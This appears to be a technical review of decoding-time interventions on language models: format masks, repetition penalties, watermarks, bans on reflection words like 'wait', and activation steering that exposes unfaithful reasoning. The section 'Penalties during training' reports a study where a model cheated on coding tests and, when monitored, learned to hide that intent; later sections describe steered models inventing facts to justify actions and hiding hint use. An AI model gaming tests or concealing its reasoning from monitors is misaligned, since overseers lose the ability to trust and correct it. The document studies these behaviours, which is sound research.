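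Size alone doesn't remove the problem. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-32B lost an average of 5.8 points when asked for a format and 8.0 when a mask was also applied. Olmo 3.1, which also has 32 billion parameters, lost 0.9 and 2.3. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) describes a weak model whose accuracy at producing JSON data rose from 0% to 75% with a mask. Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, dropped from 92.5% to 35.0% on its first attempts.

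In *The Format Tax*, the scores of three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) barely fell when the models were asked for a format, and some rose. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from long documents, commercial structured-output modes rejected some complex schemas and could lower accuracy on others. None of these comparisons included the strongest models of late 2026, so it is still uncertain how much a mask lowers their scores.

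### Repetition penalties

The most common use of logit penalties is to stop a model from repeating itself. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token already in the text, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token appears. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out when such penalties can end a loop that has already started.

Most software samples from only part of the vocabulary. A common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, then discards the rest. If the next token in a loop has a probability of 0.92, it is the only one kept, so the model always produces it. When this holds at every position, the loop can't end by chance.

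Subtracting 2 from a token's logit divides its odds by about 7.4. This lowers a probability of 0.92 to 0.61, so the model can escape the loop, but it lowers 0.99 only to 0.93, which leaves the token as the only choice. Each repetition makes the next more likely, so a loop can overcome any fixed penalty. When Chen and Wang repeated text up to 200 times, half of the sentences locked after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. A presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of passages locked in ten of the eleven models.

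A frequency penalty that counts the whole text keeps growing, and it left no passage locked at the end of the test. But some software counts only the last 64 tokens, which caps the penalty. When the same ten models ran with that setting, more than half of the passages stayed locked.

DRY, a popular alternative, penalizes a token more heavily the longer the exact repetition it would continue. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. This limits the penalty in text such as JSON, where those characters are frequent. If a loop's longest stretch without any of these characters is six tokens, the penalty can't exceed 4.3, while for eight tokens the limit is 13.1. In a controlled test, DRY failed to break 61% of locked loops with six-token stretches, but only 0.2% of those with eight-token stretches.

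A model can repeat itself endlessly even when its loops can't lock. When Chen and Wang switched off top-p for Qwen3-4B, which made locks impossible, 53 of 360 structured replies still repeated themselves up to the length limit, compared with 59 under the default settings. The chance of escape at each repetition may be too small for a reply to break out of the loop within 3,000 tokens.

Penalties also suppress necessary repetition. The DRY penalty lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. When users asked for verbatim repetition, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. Chen and Wang's replacement for DRY counts how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens. It kept mathematical accuracy at the default level, and only one of 1,800 structured replies looped to the limit. But it recovered only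 about half of what DRY had lost on a copying test.

*Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (Fan, Ma and Li, 2026) bases the repetition penalty on how common a word normally is. The formula multiplies a word's probability by 0.23 if the word is expected once in 100 tokens but appears ten times, and by 0.98 if it is expected 50 times but appears 51 times. It therefore largely spares common words, but it doesn't account for whether a rare word is repeated for a good reason, such as being the subject of the text.

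### A learned logit bias

A logit adjustment can also raise accuracy. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned one number for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and added these numbers to the logits at every step. To learn these numbers, they sampled replies to training problems and credited each token that appeared in a correct reply. They gave more credit to tokens the model had been unlikely to choose, because common tokens appear in many correct replies anyway.

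On 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the gain is only three more correct answers.

The same numbers apply in every context, so they can't steer the model to the right theorem or digit. Cohen and colleagues found that they made mathematical layout, digits and a phrase that ends the solution more likely, and made restating the question or drifting into a lesson less likely. The gain probably came from finishing and presenting answers better. The unmodified model scored only 34% on GSM8K, while the older Llama 3 8B scored 75% in the October study when it reasoned freely, which suggests that the test set-up had cost the unmodified model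 many points that were easy to recover.

A second bias, trained to shorten replies, cut Llama's average solution from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning cut it to 466. A fixed bias is much weaker than fine-tuning, but it needs no access to the weights.

### Watermarks

A watermark slightly biases a model's token choices so that a detector can later recognize its text. In a well-known 2023 design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software uses a secret rule to select part of the vocabulary at each step and adds a constant to those tokens' logits. The detector counts how often the selected tokens appear.

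If the constant is 2 and the model gives two tokens a 50% probability each, only one of which is in the favoured part, the favoured token's probability rises to 88%. If the model gives 99% probability to a token outside the favoured part and all the others are inside it, their combined probability rises from 1% to 7%. The push therefore has most effect where there are several acceptable choices, but it can still introduce mistakes into text with only one right continuation, such as a sum or a name.

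Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has a mode that avoids this systematic push. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution and picks among them using pseudorandom scores derived from a secret key. Each token keeps its natural probability when averaged over the possible keys. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Dathathri, See and colleagues reported a live trial on about 20 million replies from Google's Gemini chatbot. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and ordinary replies. The trial's size makes a large, obvious loss of quality unlikely, but the ratings are weaker evidence about accuracy because users rate few replies and may not notice a fluent factual error.

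## Experiments that ban the words a behaviour uses

Researchers also use masks to find out what particular words do. When a reasoning model writes "wait" or "hmm" in its trace, it usually then rechecks a step or tries another approach. An experimenter can mask these words and see whether the model still checks its work and gets the right answer.

The word "wait" carries some information about whether the preceding steps contain an error. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the open model OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, sometimes with an arithmetic error inserted. "Wait" appeared within the next two sentences in 74% of cases with an error and 25% of cases without one. They also examined 18 training runs that rewarded correct answers, all starting from models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the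 word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. Models can therefore learn to reason without "wait", but a model that has learned to use it may still depend on it.

### Three studies from June 2025

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced a ban called NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They ran the model QwQ-32B on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 32 times and chose frequent words from its traces. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as "but", "now", "check" and "verify". They banned every token that contained a listed word, except false matches such as "Ohio" for "oh", which they removed by hand.

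The table gives accuracy without and with the ban, and the change in trace length in brackets.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

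The traces clearly got shorter, but the changes in accuracy on AIME are too small to interpret. Each competition has 30 problems and the team ran each model five times, so a change of two percentage points is three answers out of 150.

Other models lost more accuracy. On four tests with images, accuracy fell in both models, by up to 7 points. Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues blame distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's traces. But the distilled models were also smaller than the one they were compared with, so size could explain the losses just as well. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which presents a rival method, argues that such a ban can disrupt reasoning. Its method lets the model write the words and, each time one appears, tests whether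 the model has already reasoned enough.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, masked eight expressions, including "wait", "maybe", "but" and "okay", in a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Traces became 31% shorter, while the average score on six mathematics tests barely changed, from 43.9 to 44.0. Excessive reflection or running out of tokens caused 86% of failures without the ban, but only 37% with it. Since the model failed about as often as before, failures for other reasons must have become more than four times as common.

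Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a more selective ban in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They noticed that many reflections only confirm a step that was already right, and that the model gives the first word of such a reflection a lower probability than it gives the first word of other reflections. So they masked "wait" only where its probability was below a threshold. In five models this shortened traces by 8% to 19%, with average accuracy within 0.7 points of the original. The threshold was 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the model, and they seem to have chosen it using the same test results, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

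*Oops, Wait* (2026) draws a similar distinction by tracking the probability the model assigns to the answer as the trace goes on. A "wait" that comes before this probability jumps often moves the reasoning forward, while one that comes after usually introduces a double-check of a finished solution. Banning every "wait" removes both kinds, which may be why the same ban can help on one problem and hurt on another.

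### The Kyoto experiments

Yu and colleagues, at Kyoto University, ran the fullest test of this design. They banned 31 words, including "wait", "hmm", "I", "we", "let", "try" and "assume", but allowed "but", "however" and "check". They compared the mask with an instruction to use formal language and avoid a list of words. They tested DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens.

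AIME 2024 and GSM8K test mathematics. BIG-Bench Hard is a varied set of reasoning puzzles, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The scores are Pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k replies is correct.

| Model and test | Pass@1: no ban | Instruction | Mask | Pass@16: no ban | Instruction | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 81.3 | 64.2 |
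| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 38.8 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 95.1 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

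The mask's largest gain and largest loss were both on AIME 2024. The 7B model's Pass@16 rose from 48.1 to 58.8, and the 1.5B model's Pass@1 fell from 15.1 to 10.1. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about three problems and the loss to one and a half. The instruction's AIME scores are even less reliable. They are supposed to be averages of five runs, but all eight equal a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests a single run.

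On multiple-choice tests, the gains at Pass@16 are doubtful evidence that correct reasoning became easier to reach, which is how Yu and colleagues interpret them. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one more than 80% of the time. The 1.5B model's Pass@16 was far below that, and its Pass@1 of 7.7 was also worse than guessing, so many of its replies can't have contained a usable answer. Finishing more often or varying its answers more would have raised its Pass@16 without better reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so guessing doesn't explain the gain there.

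To check whether the effect was specific to reflection words, the team also tried masking randomly chosen words, or words as frequent as the reflection words. Masking the reflection words gave a higher Pass@1 than either control in all eight combinations of model and test. On BIG-Bench Hard, for example, the 7B model scored 66.0 with reflection words masked, 61.5 with random words masked and 64.9 with equally frequent ones.

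But the control lists include "first", "total", "value" and "number", which a model needs for mathematics much more than it needs "hmm". The comparison shows that a model can do without reflection words more easily than ordinary vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence that removing them helps. On MMLU-Pro, both control masks also beat the unmasked model at both model sizes, so part of the improvement there is unrelated to reflection.

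### The 4,096-token limit

The limit on reply length could explain much of the 7B model's improvement. Liu and colleagues tested the same model on AIME 2024 with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. It used 13,782 tokens per problem on average and scored 50.8%, more than twice its score in the Kyoto experiment. The Kyoto limit was only 4,096 tokens, so the model must often have run out before reaching an answer. A mask that shortens traces lets more of them finish.

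Masking words can raise the score even if the reasoning gets worse, because more replies may finish in time. Suppose 30% of replies finish in time without the mask and 72% of those are correct, for a score of 21.6%. If 40% finish with the mask but only 60% of those are correct, the score rises to 24%.

GSM8K is a partial check, because the limit matters much less there. With the longer limit, Liu and colleagues found that the 7B model used about 1,500 tokens per problem and the 1.5B model about 700. The Kyoto mask lowered Pass@1 in both models, by 1.7 and 3.0 points. These losses are more reliable than the AIME results because GSM8K has 1,319 problems.

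On AIME 2024 itself, masking "wait" wherever its probability was below 0.9 lowered the 7B model's score from 50.8% to 47.1% under the longer limit. The drop could be due to chance, and the mask covered one word instead of 31, but there was no sign of the improvement seen in Kyoto.

The token limit doesn't explain all the results. The 1.5B model lost a third of its AIME score under the mask, even though shorter traces should have helped it too. The 7B model's Pass@16 on GSM8K rose from 97.3 to 98.3 while its Pass@1 fell. A mask forces the model onto less likely continuations, so its replies probably become more varied, which helps when one success in 16 is enough. Rerunning the Kyoto experiments with a 32,000-token limit would separate these effects.

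### Checking without the words

The mask did not stop the models from checking their work. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort replies by whether and when the model verified or revised anything. On GSM8K, almost none of the 7B model's replies changed from reflection to no reflection under the mask. In one masked reply, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350.

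On GSM8K, telling the 7B model to avoid "wait" moved many of its replies into the no-reflection category. On MMLU-Pro, however, models given this instruction sometimes wrote "wait" more often than models without it. Counting "wait" is a poor way to measure checking, because a model can keep checking its work without using the word.

The judge's labels call for some caution. Its instructions classify incomplete answers as "no reflection", so a reply that checked several steps and then ran out of tokens could count as one that never checked. The mask shortens replies, making them less likely to run out of tokens, so it may appear to preserve more reflection than it does. Kou and colleagues found a worse problem with one of two judge models they used to track revisions during training. According to that judge, the share of sentences containing a revision fell from 26% to 13%, while human experts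 found a rise from 1% to 16%. The second judge's results agreed with the experts'.

Individual examples are less vulnerable to this, and those from NoWait support the same conclusion. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B normally derived the same result five times. Under the ban, it discarded a false root and then substituted its solution into both original equations.

In another NoWait example, a model that reasons about video had to say how a pendulum's energy changes after someone adds an object. Its natural trace considered several physical possibilities and took 2,119 tokens, while the masked trace took 445. In the parts of the masked trace that Wang and colleagues print, the model describes the presenter's movements, praises the video as well structured and then gives an answer. They call this reasoning more direct, but nothing in the printed text supports the answer. A ban can evidently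 remove the visible reasons for a model's answer while leaving the answer in place.

Activation steering can target reflection without naming any words. *ReflCtrl* (2025) steered the same two DeepSeek models away from reflection on GSM8K, which reduced reflection tokens by 75% to 85% and other reasoning tokens by 34% to 44%. But the analysis identified reflection by keywords, so it would have missed the kind of checks that survived the Kyoto mask.

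### Telling a model not to mention something

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* is named after a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard not to. It compares what Llama 3.1 8B wrote when given different instructions. One prompt asked for a description of an arctic environment, and variants added "Do not mention white bear", a ban on a paraphrase such as "a large white mammal", or a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

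The reported replies under the first two bans contained no forbidden words, yet they were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to the plain prompt. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations when the instruction named the concept and 0.19 when the instruction only described it.

Both findings are weaker than they look. The analysis of the bans leaves out replies that mentioned the forbidden concept, so the zero may simply result from that exclusion. Of 408 replies per condition, 33 are missing for the direct ban and 28 for the indirect one. If all the missing replies broke the rule, the model mentioned the concept in about 8% of replies under the direct ban and 7% under the indirect one, not far below the 10% under the plain prompt.

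Replies under the unrelated ban were closer in meaning to the concept than replies under the direct ban. This comparison is biased because the unrelated condition kept replies that named the concept. Still, a ban on flowers shouldn't bring a reply closer to white bears, so some of the drift towards the concept may come from adding any "do not mention" instruction.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a ban on stating the answer. Developers sometimes give a model a question and its answer and have it write reasoning that leads from one to the other, to use as training material for other models. They tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end, to stop it from simply working backwards.

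On a normalized scale, this instruction lowered the traces' overlap with the answer's wording from 41.9 to 40.2. But a second measure, which the team calls trajectory anchoring, rose from 47.5 to 52.5. It compares how uncertain a model is about each next token of the trace when it can and cannot see the answer:

anchoring = average over tokens of [uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer]

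Uncertainty here is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. A high value means that seeing the answer makes the trace much easier to predict. Peng and colleagues explain the rise in the same way as the white bear effect, arguing that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it.

The measure could also rise without any such tracking. If a trace reveals the answer early, a model that wasn't shown the answer can read it there, and the gap between the two uncertainties shrinks. If the trace doesn't reveal the answer, the gap remains. But the two measures don't always move in opposite directions. When the model wrote an abstract plan and then followed it, both fell, to 30.3 and 33.3. The experiment therefore shows that less overlap in wording doesn't always mean less dependence on the answer, but it doesn't establish why.

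### Penalties during training

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) reports a case where a penalty applied in training had a very different result. The researchers trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its reasoning traces often stated that it intended to cheat. When the researchers penalized traces in which a monitor model detected this intent, the model learned to hide the intent and continued to cheat.

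The penalty produced this result because training changes the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose that 95 of 100 cheating replies mention the cheating and five don't. If a reply gets one point for cheating and loses one for mentioning it, only the five that don't mention it keep the point, and each update makes replies like them more common.

A decoding ban doesn't score the model's outputs or change its weights. If a model banned from writing "wait" uses other words to say the same thing, it already had some chance of producing those words, and nothing has selected them for avoiding detection.

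A ban becomes a learning signal if developers train on the masked replies. Ding and colleagues generated four of every eight practice replies with the mask on. They doubled the weight of correct masked replies and the penalty on reflection words in incorrect unmasked ones. After 80 training steps, the model's average score without any mask had risen from 43.9 to 47.9, and its replies were 15% shorter. Liu and colleagues also used their mask on some practice replies. The trained model's replies were 16% shorter than after the same training without the mask, and its accuracy was about one point lower. Neither group tested for concealment, and there is little reason to expect a model to conceal that it is checking its arithmetic.

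Words can also disappear in training when nobody penalizes them. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. They then trained it further, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens. A word's disappearance during training is therefore not by itself evidence that the model has learned to hide something.

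### Habits and intentions

The decoding bans test a habit, so their results don't easily generalise to intentions like the one in OpenAI's experiment. A model can check its work without keeping any aim from earlier in the reply, because a contradiction in the text it has just written may be enough to prompt a check. A plan to sabotage a program, however, has to guide particular choices many steps later.

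To test whether a model needs to state such a plan in order to carry it out, an experimenter would have to mask the words the model uses to state it, then count how often the sabotage still occurs. If the sabotage continued, stating the plan was not necessary for it. If the sabotage stopped, the result would be harder to interpret. Models also use their reasoning traces to work out details, so the mask might have prevented the planning without changing the aim.

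## Experiments that steer the answer and read the reasoning

Decoding bans interfere with a model's reasoning without restricting its answer. Other experiments steer the model towards a particular answer and examine the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes a convincing argument for an answer that a steering vector produced, the argument is a poor guide to where the answer came from.

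Models can get into a similar position without any steering. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9677 is prime. More than 95% of replies began with "Yes" or "No", and the models then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 was not prime and factored it as 13 × 745, which is 9685. In a separate conversation, it recognized that 13 was not a factor. Across three sets of questions, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false justifications as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%. A model that always answered "no" would also get the prime number questions wrong, but in the other two sets the wrong answer was "yes".

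*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looks for the same effect in longer texts by Qwen3 models. It reports that in the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio was 2.85 in the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. Some of this trend may be arithmetic. If 70% of a weak model's claims after a supported claim are unsupported, the ratio can't exceed 1.43, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

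### Reading the answer before the reasoning

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used activation steering to impose answers on five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. They had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement fitted a short logic puzzle, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether an action was socially acceptable. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:".

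The team recorded the residual stream at that final colon, before the model had written any reasoning. From 500 training questions per task, they computed w, the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes" minus the mean for those it answered "no". They used w as a probe. The more closely a new activation pointed along w, the more likely the answer was "yes". They measured the probe's accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

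The AUC was above 0.98 for anachronisms and social questions in all five models, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. Written reasoning helped most on logic, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, compared with 87% to 88% on anachronisms. So the answer was easiest to predict in advance on tasks where the model needed little reasoning.

The answer the probe reads early seems to be a default that written reasoning can override. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the models' answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But editing the reasoning to imply the opposite answer changed 52% to 78% of their answers on anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfect.

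### Forcing the opposite answer

Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. They added αw at every token after the prompt, at the layer where the probe worked best, with α between −20 and 20. As a control, they steered with random directions perpendicular to w, matched to it in norm.

Steering along w flipped more answers than the control did in every model and task, and it often flipped more than half. The control's flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from a model so damaged that it guesses between two options. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because the control's random directions affected them less.

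The control questions included some that the model had originally got wrong. The model was probably less confident on those, so the control may overstate how many answers a random push would flip. A more serious limitation is that the flip rates cover only replies with a readable answer. Unreadable replies became more common as α increased and forced most sweeps to stop early.

### False premises and unsupported conclusions

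GPT-5-mini then judged whether each flipped reply contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises. Suppose the question is whether the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible. The two judgements give four possible labels:

| Label | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Messi is a footballer. Free throws are part of basketball. | Implausible |
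| Confabulation | Messi is a basketball player. Free throws are part of basketball. | Plausible |
| Non-entailment | Messi is a footballer. Free throws are part of basketball. | Plausible |
| Hallucination | Messi is a tennis player. Free throws are part of basketball. | Plausible |

GPT-5-mini classified only replies with wrong answers, so each one had to contain a false premise or a bad inference, whatever caused the error. The informative result is therefore how often each fault occurred.

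Hallucination became more common with stronger steering and was most common on the logic puzzles. To check the judge's consistency, Cox and colleagues had it classify a random sample of 200 replies again, and the new labels matched the original ones for 82% of the replies. The original labels in that sample were 54% hallucination, 24% confabulation, 20% non-entailment and 2.5% sound reasoning. The sound reasoning labels must be mistakes.

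The paper emphasizes confabulation and non-entailment, but together they made up less than half of this sample. Some of the hallucinations are just the garbled text that strong steering produces. For example, one reply defending the wish to be disabled used the non-word "choyevness".

An earlier blog post by Cox, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, gave clearer cases. It covered only Gemma 2 9B, and the classified replies were about sport, with steering weak enough to leave most text readable. Of the 69 replies whose answers flipped, GPT-4 labelled 34 as non-entailment and 31 as confabulation. Evidently, a fairly capable model under moderate steering can write orderly reasoning for a wrong answer.

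The labels are less meaningful for social questions, where a "false premise" may be a matter of opinion. For example, GPT-5-mini labelled one reply confabulation for equating telling on people with whistleblowing.

### Did the vector change the conclusion or the premises?

Cox and colleagues argue that when a model's answer doesn't follow from its written reasoning (non-entailment), the reasoning didn't determine the answer. In one example, a model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then judged the statement "the sports car is the newest" to be plausible. If the reasoning had determined the answer, the model would have answered "implausible".

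However, the vector was still on when the model wrote its conclusion. Because the vector was made by subtracting "no" cases from "yes" cases, it could have made the word "plausible" more likely at that point without affecting any earlier decision. The team randomized whether option A or B meant "yes", so the vector couldn't work just by favouring a letter, but the model had often written "plausible" or "implausible" before it reached the letter. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests switching the steering off before the final answer.

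Another objection to the confabulation explanation is that steering may have changed how the model represented Messi. The reasoning would then be faithful to a false belief. Cox's blog post calls this the "corrupted beliefs" hypothesis.

The post argues against this by comparing the two directions of steering. Almost any false denial can make a plausible sentence seem implausible, but the reverse is harder because the false premise has to fit the rest of the sentence, such as that Messi plays basketball or that free throws belong to football. The steered model managed this with many sports, so the vector wasn't just making it think of one. The post concludes that the model was probably planning its reasoning to support the answer.

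But the model could produce these replies without planning. In these questions, a sentence is usually plausible when the athlete and the action belong to the same sport, so w may partly represent that match. One steered reply correctly called De'Aaron Fox a basketball player and then described a bicycle kick as common in basketball. Whichever sport came first, steering could produce that sentence just by pushing the model towards "these match" as it names the second sport. The later paper is more cautious than the post, interpreting w as a concept such as plausibility and leaving open whether the steering changes an earlier decision.

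Zhang and colleagues' check could help decide between these explanations. An experimenter could leave the vector on and ask, in a separate conversation, which sport Messi plays. If the model answered "basketball", steering would have changed the belief, at least temporarily. If it answered "football", the false premise would depend on the conclusion the model was defending.

### Models trained to reason

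Cox and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms. Even on that task, steering flipped hardly any more answers than the control did. The researchers suggest that such models settle most answers during the written reasoning.

Experiments with other reasoning models make that explanation doubtful. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B towards or away from calling a tool, a function that software runs for the model. A probe predicted the choice before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. At the highest strengths, steering flipped 11% to 79% of decisions. A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision, applied to activations of similar size, flipped none.

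They left GPT-OSS out of their steering experiments because they judged that a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, needed a different steering technique. The poor results with GPT-OSS may therefore come from the method rather than the model's training.

Reasoning didn't protect Qwen3-4B from steering either. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it answered directly. The steering vector was applied throughout the reply, so it affected more tokens when the reply was longer.

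In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, the model wrote in its reasoning that the tool was for volume, then concluded that setting the volume to 100 was the right action.

Two judge models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how the steered reasoning differed from the original. They agreed on a label for 161 of the decisions that steering flipped towards calling a tool. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, values or user intentions, and in another 48 it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak excuse. The judges also agreed on a label for 88 flips away from calling a tool. The steered model invented support in only four of these. In most of the others, it hesitated at length, wavered between actions, or argued fluently for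 the new action.

The difference probably arises because a model can't call an unsuitable tool without filling in values that the user never gave, but it can decline a suitable one just by raising doubts. One steered model declined to search for a salon in Pleasanton, reasoning that the user hadn't named the state. The judges also knew which replies were steered and in which direction, which could have influenced their labels.

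Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the reasoning as rationalizing a decision that steering had already changed. The vector may instead have influenced the reasoning sentence by sentence, and the reasoning then led to the action. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post about models given hidden hints, argues that unfaithful traces are often not purely after-the-fact justifications, and that the hidden information nudges the reasoning as the model writes it. In the volume example, the steered reasoning is bad, but the tool call does follow from it. The trace doesn't mention the steering, but it may still be part of how the model reached its decision.

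### Steering whether a step matters

Researchers have also tried to control how much a model relies on its reasoning. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, first measured the influence of individual steps. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how much its probability for the original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps changed too:

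score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

They call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored that low. But a low-scoring step isn't necessarily a pretence, because it may repeat a calculation the model has already done or help the model write later steps without changing its immediate answer.

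The team took the difference of means between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and called it the TrueThinking direction. They applied it only to the tokens of one step, in two tests. In the first, the model had ignored a step containing a wrong number and answered correctly, and they steered it to take the step into account. In the second, the wrong number had misled the model, and they steered the opposite way to make it ignore the step.

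In a distilled Qwen model, a direction computed from one mathematics competition also worked on MATH. In the first test, it turned 50% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 2% for a random vector. In the second, it restored 69% of the correct answers, compared with 30% for a random vector. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model, where the direction turned 14% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 5% for a random vector, and restored 54%, compared with 48%. These figures come from the best layer for each vector.

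The first test counts any wrong answer as a success, so it doesn't show that the model used the particular wrong number, and a vector that disrupted arithmetic would also pass. The second test is more convincing because the model has to reach the right answer, although random vectors often achieved that too. A further experiment used cases where the model had written a correct check of its work and then ignored it. Steering along the TrueThinking direction on those checks corrected up to 51% of the answers.

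*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a related method failed. Its steering vector came from a probe that identified replies in which an error carried through to the answer. Steering with this vector changed error rates no more than steering in a random direction did. The vector had length 1 and the multiplier never exceeded 10, so the steering may have been too weak. The result still shows that a direction that predicts whether a model relies on an error doesn't necessarily control whether it does.

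### Unfaithful reasoning without steering

Models also leave out influences on their answers when nobody touches their activations. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. The models chose the hinted wrong answer 10,506 times. Young searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for words related to the hint:

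| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and final reply | 32.4% |
| Final reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the final reply would therefore find no mention of the hint in about two thirds of these cases, while the reasoning omitted it in about one eighth. The share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

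These figures are rough. The search terms included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint, while a paraphrase of the hint counted as an omission. Young also attributed every wrong answer that matched the hint to the hint, although the models might have given some of those answers anyway.

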